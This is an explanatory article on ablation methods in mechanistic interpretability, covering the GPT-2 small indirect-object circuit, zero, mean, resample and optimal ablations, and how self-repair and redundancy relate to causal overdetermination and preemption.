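# Ablation methods and the reality of redundancy in neural networks

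## Transformer components, interventions and the name-finding circuit in GPT-2

Ablation is the practice of removing or overwriting part of a trained neural network to learn what that part does. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its outputs. As in lesion studies in neuroscience, if a behaviour disappears when a part is removed, researchers infer that the behaviour depended on that part. It is harder to interpret an ablation that the behaviour survives. Often little changes, or other parts seem to take over, and researchers then describe the network as redundant or self-repairing. But ablation also puts the network into a state it was not in before, so the part may have been redundant, or removing it may have changed what the researchers were measuring.

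Much of the evidence comes from one small task in one language model, GPT-2 small. The task is to work out who in a sentence receives something from whom.

### How a transformer adds up its parts

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each token is first represented as a vector, a list of 768 numbers that encodes the token and its position in the sequence. Twelve layers then modify these vectors. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by an MLP.

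*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each token position as a residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of every component so far. It does no computation itself, but later components read from it. A contribution stays in the sum until a later component adds its negative, so a head in the tenth layer can read what a head in the second layer wrote without the layers between passing it on. A researcher can also delete one component without disconnecting the others, because the deletion only removes one term from the sum.

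Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one token position to another. A head compares a query vector, computed from the stream at its own position, with a key vector from each position up to and including its own. Closer matches get more weight, and researchers say that a head "attends" to a word when they mean that it gives weight to that word's position. The head then takes a weighted average of information from those positions, multiplies it by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at its own position. The weights are computed separately from the information being copied, so an earlier head can change which positions a later head attends to by altering only the later head's query. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, twelve in each layer. Heads in the same layer work in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently.

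A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the stream through a nonlinear function and adds a fixed vector to it, scaled by the strength of the response.

Before each of these layers reads the stream, and once more at the end, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and rescales the vector to a standard size. The scaling factor depends on the whole sum, so if deleting a large contribution shrinks the vector, every remaining contribution counts for more.

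At the last position, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum of the components' outputs, each logit can be split into one contribution from each component if we hold the last normalisation's scaling factor at its original value, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues did in *The Hydra Effect* (2023).

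When there are two plausible answers, researchers usually measure the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. If "Mary" is right and "John" is wrong, the difference is logit(Mary) − logit(John). Its exponential gives the odds, so at 0 the two names are equally probable, and at 3 Mary is about twenty times as probable as John. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure to the alternatives. If a component raises both logits equally, its effect cancels out. The measure is also nearly linear in the residual stream, so a component that adds 1 to the difference does so more or less regardless of what the other components add, whereas adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. But the difference also grows when John's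 logit falls and Mary's stays the same, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the separate logits as well.

### Setting a variable and letting the rest run

An intervention sets an internal variable to a value the researcher chooses and lets the rest of the computation run. For example, a researcher can run the network on a sentence, replace the output of one attention head with another vector, and let every later component compute as usual from the altered residual stream. In the notation of causal inference, which McGrath and colleagues apply to transformers, do(Z = z′) replaces the function that normally determines Z with the constant z′ and leaves every other function unchanged. A component is anything a researcher can intervene on in this way, such as a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a direction in the space of activations (the values the network computes on a given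 input).

Ablation is an intervention that replaces a component's output with a value that should carry no information about the current input, such as a vector of zeros, an average, or the component's output on another sentence.

Neural networks are in one respect ideal for this kind of work, because researchers know every parameter, can read every variable, and can run the same input with and without the intervention. Epidemiologists can do none of this with the populations they study. But the network's variables are unlabelled, so researchers don't know what they mean.

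Researchers also have to decide whether other components can respond to an intervention. The direct effect of a component is its contribution straight to the output, with all other components held at their original values. The total effect is the change in the output once everything downstream has responded to the intervention. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. If the total effect is much smaller than the direct effect, changes in later components have made up for part of the loss, and that part is called the compensation.

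### Finding the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, and the mean logit difference between the two names was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1.

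A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits and traced something close to this procedure through 26 of the 144 heads. They sorted these 26 heads into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Position in the sample sentence | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "went", after the first "John" | Record that the word before was "John" |
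| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Second "John" | Produce the same signal by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Final "to" | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Final "to" | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
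| Backup name movers | 8 | Final "to" | Contribute little in the intact model, more once the name movers are gone |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here John. These heads read the repetition signal at the second "John" and write into the queries of the name movers, which would otherwise attend more to John. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with outputs from sentences in which the two people had swapped roles, so the heads carried the wrong name and the wrong position. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, which means the model now predicted John by almost as large a margin as it had predicted Mary, although the input sentence had not changed.

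Two of the classes do not fit this procedure. The negative name movers work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which reduces the loss when it is wrong. The researchers found the backup name movers only because they knocked out all three name movers and saw the logit difference fall by just 5 percent.

In this literature, a circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that is responsible for some behaviour. Its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's performance when researchers knock out everything outside it. The 26 heads came within 0.46 of the full model's score of 3.56, retaining 87 percent of its performance.

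That figure is an average over sentences that the model nearly always gets right. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examined the rare failures separately. When the heads outside the circuit were replaced by their averages, the circuit picked the same name as the full model on 99.5 percent of the prompts that the model answers correctly, but on only 15 percent of those it gets wrong. Restoring some of the omitted heads at particular positions raised the share of reproduced errors from 14 to 75 percent on a fresh test set, with almost no loss elsewhere. So heads that can be removed with little damage to the average score were still influencing the answer on particular sentences, sometimes for the worse.

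The MLP layers pose a similar puzzle. The circuit consists only of attention heads, and the main experiments left the MLPs running. In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues knocked out the MLP layers one at a time, and only the first seemed to matter much. But when they knocked out the other eleven together, the logit difference dropped to −1.1, and the model could no longer do the task.

### Why researchers still use a model from 2019

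OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. The small version has about 124 million parameters, and in 2022 Wang and colleagues acknowledged that it was already orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models. They defended studying it by analogy with model organisms in biology, where close study of one species yields findings that apply more widely.

Researchers still use the IOI circuit as a test case mainly because so much is known about it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls it the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model. People worked it out by hand, down to token positions and the roles of groups of heads, and found the backups by removing heads in groups as well as singly. Later researchers mostly use automated methods to rank components one at a time, and such a ranking can miss a backup. The hand-made labels for GPT-2 small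 therefore give anyone with a new method something to test it against that the method did not produce. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, uses the task for this purpose, and gives as a further reason that all six of its main algorithms fit comfortably on a model of this size. The task is also part of *MIB* (2025), a shared benchmark for interpretability methods, with 10,000 examples in each split of the data. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) developed an account of self-repair on four models of seven to nine billion parameters, then tested whether it also held in GPT-2 small.

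Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn against assuming that heads divide labour so cleanly in other models or on other tasks. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that directly influenced the answer did not attend to the two names at all. The circuit is best used as a known case for comparing competing procedures, and it is weak evidence about how common any of its features are.

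### The weights stay fixed

In all these experiments, the network's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. This is normal practice. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a search for backup heads in this same circuit, reports freezing all weights and doing no training. A brain can form new connections in the weeks after a stroke, and a network that is pruned and then retrained can relearn some of what it lost, but neither kind of change can happen during a single run through a frozen network. If a later head contributes more after an ablation, it is computing the same function as before on a different input.

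A toy model from McGrath and colleagues shows how a fixed function can produce the appearance of repair. Let u be the input, let the component under study compute x = u, and let the output be y = x + f(x, u), where f stands for everything downstream. Suppose first that f returns 0 whenever x equals u, and returns u otherwise. In the intact model, f adds nothing and y = u. If x is set to 0, f returns u, so the output is still u. Suppose instead that f(x, u) = −x. The output is then 0 with or without the component, because f always cancels x. The ablation has no total effect in either model, and f is the same function before and after it. But in the first model the ablation causes a dormant function to contribute, while in the second it only removes what f was already cancelling.

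Self-repair, then, is compensation within a single run of a network whose weights stay fixed, and the trained network could already do this before anyone removed a component. This ability needs explaining because no component goes missing in ordinary use, and McGrath and colleagues remark that parameters used to survive such a loss seem wasted.

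## What replaces a removed component: zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Deleting a head's term from the residual stream is the same as replacing it with a vector of zeros. The next layer still receives a full vector at each position, and nothing in that vector marks the head as missing. So every ablation replaces the component's output with another value, and that value affects what later layers compute.

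Zero is no more neutral than other values. In *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of attention heads in models trained to reason, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) split a head's output on a prompt x into two parts, a(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is the head's average output over many prompts and δ(x) is the deviation from that average on x. Setting the output to zero removes both parts, while setting it to the average removes only δ(x). The difference matters when μ is large, because the later layers were trained with μ always present. Suppose a head adds about 5 along some direction on every prompt, and a later neuron fires only when the total along that direction exceeds 4. Zeroing the head may silence the neuron on every prompt, even though the head's contribution carried no information about the prompt.

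Researchers could train a network to treat zero as "missing". *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) discusses doing this with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. But this would produce a different network from the one under study, and the training would reward it for spreading the same computation over several components, creating some of the redundancy that researchers wanted to measure.

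### Six replacements

Let A(x) be the component's output on input x, M(x) the intact network's output, and M(x; a) the network's output when a researcher sets the component's output to a. Li and Janson measure the damage by the ablation loss gap, Δ, which is the average of L(M(x; a), M(x)) over the inputs of a task. The loss function L measures how far the altered output is from the intact one, so a change counts as damage even when it corrects a mistake.

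In the formulas below, E is an average over the task's inputs, x′ is an input drawn independently of x, and π(x) is an altered version of x.

| Ablation | Value that replaces A(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | E[A(x′)] |
| Resample | A(x′) |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)) |
| Counterfactual-mean | E[A(π(x′))] |
| Optimal | a*, the constant a for which E[L(M(x; a), M(x))] is smallest |

Zero ablation removes everything the component adds to the sum, including its constant part. Mean ablation keeps the constant part, so the loss reflects only the variation between inputs. If the rest of the network were linear in the component's output and the loss were squared error, the mean would be the best constant. But the later layers of a transformer are far from linear, and the mean may be a value that the component never produces.

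Resample ablation replaces a component's output with one that the component produced, usually on a different input. The resulting loss measures how much it matters that the output comes from the current input.

For counterfactual ablation, a researcher gives each input a partner that differs only in the information of interest. On the name task, the partner is the same sentence with different random names. The component's output on the partner still fits the wording and length of the original sentence, so the loss mostly reflects the names. This works only where such partners exist. Li and Janson give the example of testing the effect of the word "not" by comparing "Paris is a city in the country of" with "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts every later word by one position, so copying outputs by position would put the output for "a" where the output for "city" belongs.

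Counterfactual-mean ablation replaces the component's output with a single constant, its average over all the altered inputs. Wang and colleagues used this kind of average in their study of the name-finding circuit.

Optimal ablation also uses a constant, which Li and Janson find by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent to reduce the loss. The resulting loss measures how well the network can do when the component's output is the same for every input.

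They call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input. Five of the six are total. Counterfactual ablation is partial because A(π(x)) still carries information about x, such as its wording. Adding random noise to A(x), another common method, is also partial because the result still depends on the original value.

Even a mean can leak information if it is taken over too few sentences. Li and Janson take a separate mean for each token position, but the sentences in the name task differ in length. At the last position of the longest sentence, the mean would come from that sentence alone and equal its original value, so they pool all positions beyond the length of the shortest sentence.

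### The same component under all six

In a simple example, a network has four equally common inputs, on which one component outputs 2, 4, 6 and 20. The rest of the network passes this number on but caps it at 8, so the intact network outputs 2, 4, 6 and 8. The loss is the squared difference between the altered and intact outputs, averaged over the four inputs.

For the two counterfactual ablations, suppose that the first two inputs share one sentence template and the last two share another. Each template has a neutral version without the information that matters for the task. The component outputs 4 on the first template's neutral version and 8 on the second's.

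| Ablation | Replacement on the four inputs | Network's outputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | (4 + 16 + 36 + 64) / 4 = 30 |
| Mean | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | (36 + 16 + 4 + 0) / 4 = 14 |
| Resample | 2, 4, 6 or 20 at random | 2, 4, 6 or 8 at random | (14 + 6 + 6 + 14) / 4 = 10 |
| Counterfactual-mean | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | (16 + 4 + 0 + 4) / 4 = 6 |
| Optimal | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5 |
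| Counterfactual | 4, 4, 8, 8 | 4, 4, 8, 8 | (4 + 0 + 4 + 0) / 4 = 2 |

In the resample row, the four numbers in brackets are the losses for each of the four values that a researcher might draw.

The loss ranges from 2 to 30 across the rows, even though the component and the network are the same. Mean ablation does worse than a random draw here because the single output of 20 raises the mean to 8. Counterfactual ablation has the lowest loss, but only because its replacement still depends on which template the input came from.

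### Losing information and inserting it

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement does damage. The first is deletion, which removes information about x that A(x) carried and later layers needed. The second, which they call spoofing, gives later layers false information. Those layers may then process x as if it were some other input, or the false information may conflict with what the remaining components carry and put the later layers in states that never arose in training.

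Both appear in the example. Mean ablation makes the network output 8 on every input, which is its normal output for the fourth, while zero ablation makes it output 0, which it never does in normal use.

A smaller example from Li and Janson shows how much the distinction can matter. A classifier has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. When intact, it assigns probability 1 to a different label for each input. Without the component's information, a sensible output would be a probability of one half for each label. The loss, measured by KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another), would then be log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's output from the other input, the classifier assigns probability 1 to the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

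The inserted value in that case is an ordinary output of the component, so spoofing doesn't require an unusual activation. Even a very unusual replacement does no harm if the later layers respond to it exactly as they would have responded to the original.

### Why the optimal constant gives the smallest loss

A researcher measuring how much a component matters wants to isolate the effect of deleting its information. Every total ablation deletes all the information that the component carried about the input, so any difference in loss between two total ablations must come from what they put in its place. Li and Janson conclude that the total ablation with the smallest loss gives the best estimate of the effect of deletion, and they prove that optimal ablation has the smallest loss.

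Let g(a) be the average loss when the constant a replaces the component's value on every input. Optimal ablation uses the constant a* that minimizes g. Any other total ablation draws its replacement from a distribution that does not depend on the input; for zero and mean ablation, this distribution contains a single value. Because the replacement is independent of the input, its expected loss is the average of g(a) over that distribution. This average cannot be smaller than g(a*), the minimum of g, so no total ablation has a lower expected loss than optimal ablation.

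In the example, resampling draws 2, 4, 6 or 20, for which g is 14, 6, 6 and 14. The average is 10, while g(5) is 5. Counterfactual ablation's loss of 2 does not contradict the proof, which does not cover replacements that depend on the input.

The theorem is about the true minimum, but gradient descent may stop short of it, so the loss that researchers measure is an upper bound on the optimal loss. Some spoofing can remain even at the minimum. If a component normally gives precise information about the input, every value it could take may convey specific information to the later layers, in which case no constant is neutral.

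Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed "peak ablation", which sets each neuron to its most common value, a constant that needs no search. Most of the neurons they examined had values spread evenly around zero, which may be why zero and mean ablation often do quite well, but some had their peak elsewhere, and some had two peaks. When they ablated a random half of the attention neurons in the language model Mistral 7B, its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1 percent to 51.3 with peak values, 49.7 with means and 48.0 with zeros. With values taken from random or generated text, it fell to between 18 and 27 percent. But in a vision model, peak, mean and zero ablation were indistinguishable, and in the language model RoBERTa, with 90 percent of the neurons ablated, peak values did worse than means or zeros.

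### Results on the name task

Li and Janson compared all six ablations on the name task in GPT-2 small. They ablated every attention head and MLP layer one at a time and measured the loss as KL divergence from the intact model's predictions.

| Ablation | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 | 0.0584 |
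| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 | 0.0405 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 | 0.0559 |
| Counterfactual-mean | 31.7% | 0.833 | 0.0412 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 | 0.0035 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 | 0.0296 |

By the argument above, for the median component, about nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation came from the replacement values rather than from the missing information. The share was about two thirds for mean ablation and about four fifths for resampling. Using the raw loss to measure a component's importance would therefore mostly measure the side effects of the replacement.

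The resampling loss also depends on how researchers built the dataset. The templates for the name sentences differ in structure, so a value from another sentence usually belongs to a different word in a different place. Li and Janson also tested GPT-2 on prompts such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", where the right continuation is a later year. These prompts all share one template, and the resampling loss was relatively low.

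The rank correlations measure how closely each method's ranking of components by importance matches the ranking from counterfactual ablation, with 1 meaning the same order. Li and Janson compare against counterfactual ablation because it changes only the names in the sentence, and so causes fewer conflicts with the other components. Zero ablation correlates much less well than the other methods, so using it to pick the most important heads would give a noticeably different list.

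The standard of comparison has weaknesses too. For the median component, the optimal and counterfactual losses are close, but the average counterfactual loss is more than eight times the average optimal loss, so a minority of components must account for most of the gap. These may be the components that carry names, since counterfactual ablation gives later layers a specific wrong name, which can raise the loss far more than giving them no name. But those components would also matter most for the task, so optimal ablation may also understate their importance.

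### Whether the best constant hides importance

Optimal ablation searches for the least damaging constant, so it might make an important component look dispensable. It will do so if a head adds the same vector on every input and the network needs that vector. The search can reproduce the vector, so the measured increase in loss is zero, while zeroing the head might severely damage the model. Whether this hides something depends on what the researcher wants to know. The replacement loses no information, because the head's output doesn't vary with the input, but the network still needs that output.

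The choice of task matters for the same reason. A head that detects which language a text is in would contribute nothing on a dataset written entirely in English. Its optimal loss there could be close to zero, which would be accurate for that dataset but would understate the head's importance in general.

A more serious problem is that an optimal constant may help the network as well as avoid harming it. A constant tuned by gradient descent might, for example, strengthen the contributions of other components and so partly compensate for the information that the ablation deleted. This could explain some of the difference between the mean loss and the optimal loss, all of which Li and Janson attribute to spoofing by the mean. The same applies to other constants they compare with the optimal one. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the loss is the smallest possible, not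 how the network achieves it.

Li and Janson limit how much a constant can do. When they ablate a head, they allow only constants in the small set of directions the head can write to. A constant is also the same for every sentence, so it cannot indicate which of two random names is the right one. When they ablate connections between components, they use one constant per component, although the method would permit one per connection. They concede that separate constants might increase what the network can compute.

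They also acknowledge that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms that the intact network did not use for the task. They think this is unlikely on a sufficiently complex task, because a network with many dormant mechanisms would be wasting capacity. That is not very reassuring for the name task, where Wang and colleagues found eight backup name movers. The constant that minimises the loss may well be one that activates such backups.

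A high optimal loss is stronger evidence about redundancy than a low one. Unless the search missed a better constant, a high loss means that no input-independent replacement would do better, and that the remaining components, with their current weights, cannot fully make up for the missing information. A low optimal loss shows that the remaining components can do the task when the ablated component is set to a suitable value. It doesn't show that they were already doing it in the intact network, or that they could still do it if the component were removed another way.

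### Cases where the choice changed the conclusion, and one where it did not

How good Wang and colleagues' handmade circuit looks depends on what replaces the ablated connections. Li and Janson tested the circuit by ablating every connection outside it, and used an algorithm to search for better circuits. With mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, the algorithm found circuits with fewer connections and 84 to 85 percent lower loss. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29 percent lower loss.

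Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method, reasoning that people who understood the mechanism in detail had probably picked the right components. This gives the method some support, but the argument assumes that the circuit is nearly complete, and Zhang and colleagues found that heads outside it influence the model's rare errors. We would also expect this result if tuned constants made up for connections missing from the circuit.

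A causal link can also appear under one ablation and vanish under another. In a 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, zeroing one attention head cut the activity of a feature (a learned direction in the residual stream) that responds to repeated words by 57 percent. Replacing the head's output with its mean instead increased the feature's activity by 7 percent. No other head in the layer changed it by more than about 14 percent under mean ablation. The feature may have depended on the head's constant output rather than on anything the head computed from the prompt. The experiment covered a single layer and did not include resampling, so it does not establish how often such reversals happen.

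Park and colleagues tested whether heads that became active during reasoning training mattered more than heads that had been active only in the original model. In a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered the score on a set of problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition, from 66.2 to 59.0. Zeroing the original model's heads lowered it to 53.0. In a pilot with mean ablation and five heads in each group, ablating either group lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. So zero ablation suggested that the original model's heads mattered more for these problems, while mean ablation showed almost no difference between the groups.

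Park and colleagues attribute the weaker separation under mean ablation to the lack of a suitable average. Their prompts vary in length, content and stage of reasoning, so a mean over all of them may fit none of them well. They used zero ablation for the main experiments as a deliberately harsh test, and they interpret a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when the alternative is removing them completely. That interpretation is careful, but better separation is a weak reason to prefer zero ablation. The separation may come from removing the heads' constant outputs, in which case it would not show which group does the reasoning.

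Elsewhere the choice of replacement made little difference. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether a task's circuit is specific to that task, using six tasks and five models of up to about four billion parameters. They removed each task's own circuit, then the other tasks' circuits, and compared the drops in accuracy. When the circuits consisted of whole heads and MLP layers, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The difference was 29.4 points when the circuits consisted of individual MLP neurons. These figures are for zero ablation and one of the two circuit-finding methods they used.

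They then repeated the main tests with means taken over altered inputs, which Li and Janson call counterfactual-mean ablation. The two differences became 1.6 and 36.1 points. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops under the two ablations correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLP layers and 0.86 for neurons. Mean ablation therefore supported the same conclusion, that the neurons are specific to a task and the larger units are not.

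The design of Li and Subramani's experiment probably helped, because they compare one removal with another of the same kind, so some of the damage from the replacement itself cancels out. The contrast they were looking for was also very large, whereas Park and colleagues compared two small groups of heads that differed by six points.

Individual figures varied more with the ablation method. Li and Subramani also measured how much accuracy a model lost when they removed a task's circuit, subtracted the loss from removing the same number of random components, and divided the difference by the model's original accuracy. For neuron circuits that their second method found in the two Llama 3.2 models, the results were 0.48 and 0.49 under zero ablation, and 0.39 and 0.36 under mean ablation.

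## What "redundant" can mean when removing a part changes little

Suppose a researcher replaces a head's output with a sensible substitute and the model's answer barely changes. The head may have been inactive, or it may have been one of two active heads, either of which was enough on its own. Alternatively, a dormant backup may have started contributing, or a component that had been opposing the head may have stopped. Layer normalisation may instead have scaled up the remaining outputs.

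Of the five situations, the network is redundant only when two heads each suffice or when a backup takes over, because it then contains a second part that can do the removed part's job.

### Direct effect, total effect and compensation

A toy equation for each situation helps show the differences. Let y be the output, such as a logit difference, and let a be the contribution of the component under study. Ablation sets a to 0. The direct effect, D, is the fall in y when every other component keeps its original value. The total effect, T, is the fall in y once the other components respond. The compensation is C = D − T.

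Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call the same quantity self-repair and define it using changes instead of falls: self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE, where DE is the head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. In their example, a head contributes 0.5 to that logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

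This calculation assumes that the replacement contributes nothing to the logit. That is roughly true of an output taken from unrelated text, which Rushing and Nanda used. If the replacement contributed 0.1, the swap's direct effect would be only 0.4, and the same fall of 0.2 would imply a compensation of 0.2.

McGrath and colleagues instead calculate compensation by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later attention and MLP layers. Because the components' outputs add, the two methods give the same result if the scaling factor of the final normalisation stays fixed. Rushing and Nanda let the factor change and attribute any remainder to that change.

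Compensation is therefore a net figure. A value of 0.6 might consist of 0.3 from a backup, 0.4 from a counterweight and 0.1 from rescaling, minus 0.2 because another component depended on the head's output and now does worse. Compensation can also be negative, for example when an early head has almost no direct effect but a large total effect because it only supplies information to later heads. Rushing and Nanda use the term "downstream breakage" for negative compensation in a head with a positive direct effect. Compensation can also exceed the direct effect, in which case removing the head improves the output.

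### An idle part, and two parts that each suffice

For an idle part, let y = b, with b = 1. The component's contribution a does not appear in the equation, so D and T are both 0.

Now let y = max(a, b), with a = b = 1. Setting a to 0 leaves y = max(0, 1) = 1. Because b does not change when a is ablated, holding b fixed makes no difference, and D and T are again both 0. The same is true of ablating b. A researcher who removed the components one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although y drops to 0 when both are removed.

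Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that an effect has several causes, each sufficient without the others. It is a problem for ablation, which relies on the idea that an effect would not have happened without its cause. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw and also without Billy's, so by this test neither throw was a cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability researchers have inherited this problem along with the idea.

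In Mueller's version for networks, two neurons each excite a third, whose response levels off. One might detect geographical terms and the other political terms, while the third predicts the names of countries. On a narrow set of texts, either of the first two alone could bring the third close to its maximum. Removing one would then change little, even though they detect different things.

The levelling off is essential. Without it, two heads that each raise the logit difference by 1 would give y = a + b = 2, because contributions to the residual stream add. Removing either head would lower y by 1, so a researcher would find both. Mueller concedes that the effects of several causes in a neural network are usually additive in this way, and in 2024 knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

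The same two heads can still be redundant for the model's accuracy, even if they aren't redundant for its logit difference. If the researcher records only whether the model ranks Mary above John, then y = 2 and y = 1 both count as correct, so either head is enough on its own.

### A dormant backup

Let y = a + b, with a = 1 and b = 1 − a. In the intact network, b is 0 and y is 1. Setting a to 0 raises b to 1 and leaves y at 1, so T = 0. If we also hold b at 0, y falls to 0, so D = 1. The compensation is 1, meaning b fully makes up for the loss of a.

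This is a case of what Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, called preemption, in which one event causes an effect that another would have caused if the first had been absent. In a standard example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him. The other sees her pull the trigger and does not shoot, though he would have if she had not. Her shot therefore caused the dictator's death even though he would have died without it.

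Lewis's solution was to look for a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. The second assassin has stood down by the time the bullet is in the air, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin taking aim. No such chain leads from the second assassin to the death.

Measuring a direct effect works similarly. Holding b at 0 is like taking away the bullet after the second assassin has stood down, and the output then falls by the full amount. This does not help with overdetermination, because the other component is already active in the intact network and holding it fixed keeps it active. Lewis set symmetrical overdetermination aside, saying he had no firm opinions about such cases.

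Mueller treats the backup heads in the name task as a case of preemption, and says that simple ablations would reveal the active component but not its backup. This is true if the backup compensates only partly, or if the researcher also measures direct effects. If the backup is complete, as in the toy equation, ablating *a* does not change *y*, and a researcher who looked only at the output would miss both components.

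Ablating the backup in the intact network gives D = 0 and T = 0, because b is already 0. A component with no measurable effect may therefore be a backup for another component that is still working.

Lewis's chains fail in a variant called late preemption. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, and Billy's then passes through the place where the bottle stood. The shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's rock at any point in the rock's flight, because Billy's is still coming and would break the bottle anyway. In 2000 Lewis proposed testing instead whether small changes in how or when the cause occurs would change how or when the effect occurs. If Suzy's rock were a little lighter, the bottle would break differently, while a small change to Billy's throw would make no difference.

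The same test can be useful in a network. Let y = max(a, b) with a = 1 and b = 0.9. Moving a up or down by 0.05 moves y by the same amount, while moving b by 0.05 doesn't change y, so a alone is setting the output. Removing a could make it look unimportant, because y falls by only 0.1.

### A counterweight

Suppose y = a + c, where c = −0.8a and a = 1 in the intact network. Then c is −0.8 and y is 0.2. Setting a to 0 makes c and y 0 as well, so the total effect of a on y is 0.2. If c is instead held at −0.8 when a is set to 0, y falls from 0.2 to −0.8, so the direct effect is 1.

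No component has taken over the function, even though a compensation of 0.8 looks like 80 percent repair. The two components' combined contribution fell from 0.2 to zero.

Rushing and Nanda give an example of the same form, in which a later component cancels 70 percent of an earlier one's contribution. They call the change after ablation "anti-erasure" and, following their formula, count it as a kind of self-repair. This is harmless if self-repair only means that the output changed less than the direct effect predicted, but it misleads readers who take it to mean that the network has a spare component.

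A component can oppose another without compensating for its removal. Suppose both respond to an earlier signal u, with a = u, c = −0.8u and u = 1. Setting a to 0 leaves c at −0.8, because c does not depend on a. The direct and total effects are both 1, so there is no compensation. Rushing and Nanda therefore use the term "erasure" only when the opposing component is causally downstream of the one it opposes.

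### Rescaling by layer normalisation

In the last situation, no other head or MLP layer changes its output. Suppose the final vector has two entries, (6, 8), and only the first counts towards the answer. Normalisation divides the vector by a factor S, here its length of 10, so the output is y = 6/10 = 0.6.

Suppose also that one head wrote half of this vector, (3, 4), and the other components wrote the rest. Without the head, the vector is (3, 4) and its length is 5, so y = 3/5 = 0.6, and T = 0. With S held at 10, y would have been 0.3, so D = 0.3. Dividing by a smaller number accounts for all of the compensation, which is complete.

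Rushing and Nanda derive the general formula for a head whose output goes straight to the final vector. Let S be the scaling factor before the ablation and S′ the factor after it. If the factor had stayed at S, the new logit would be logit + ΔDE. Dividing by S′ instead multiplies this by S/S′, and subtracting the original logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

The first term is the amplification of the existing logit. The second is the head's lost contribution, which the new factor also amplifies. In the toy example, S/S′ is 2 and the two terms are 0.6 and −0.6.

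Ratios in real models are much closer to 1. Rushing and Nanda calculate that rescaling by a ratio of 1.02 would add 0.2 to a gap of 10 between the logits of two tokens. They regard a head's direct effect as significant once it exceeds about 1, so an extra 0.2 is enough to matter. On the name task, where the average logit difference is 3.56, the same ratio would add only 0.07.

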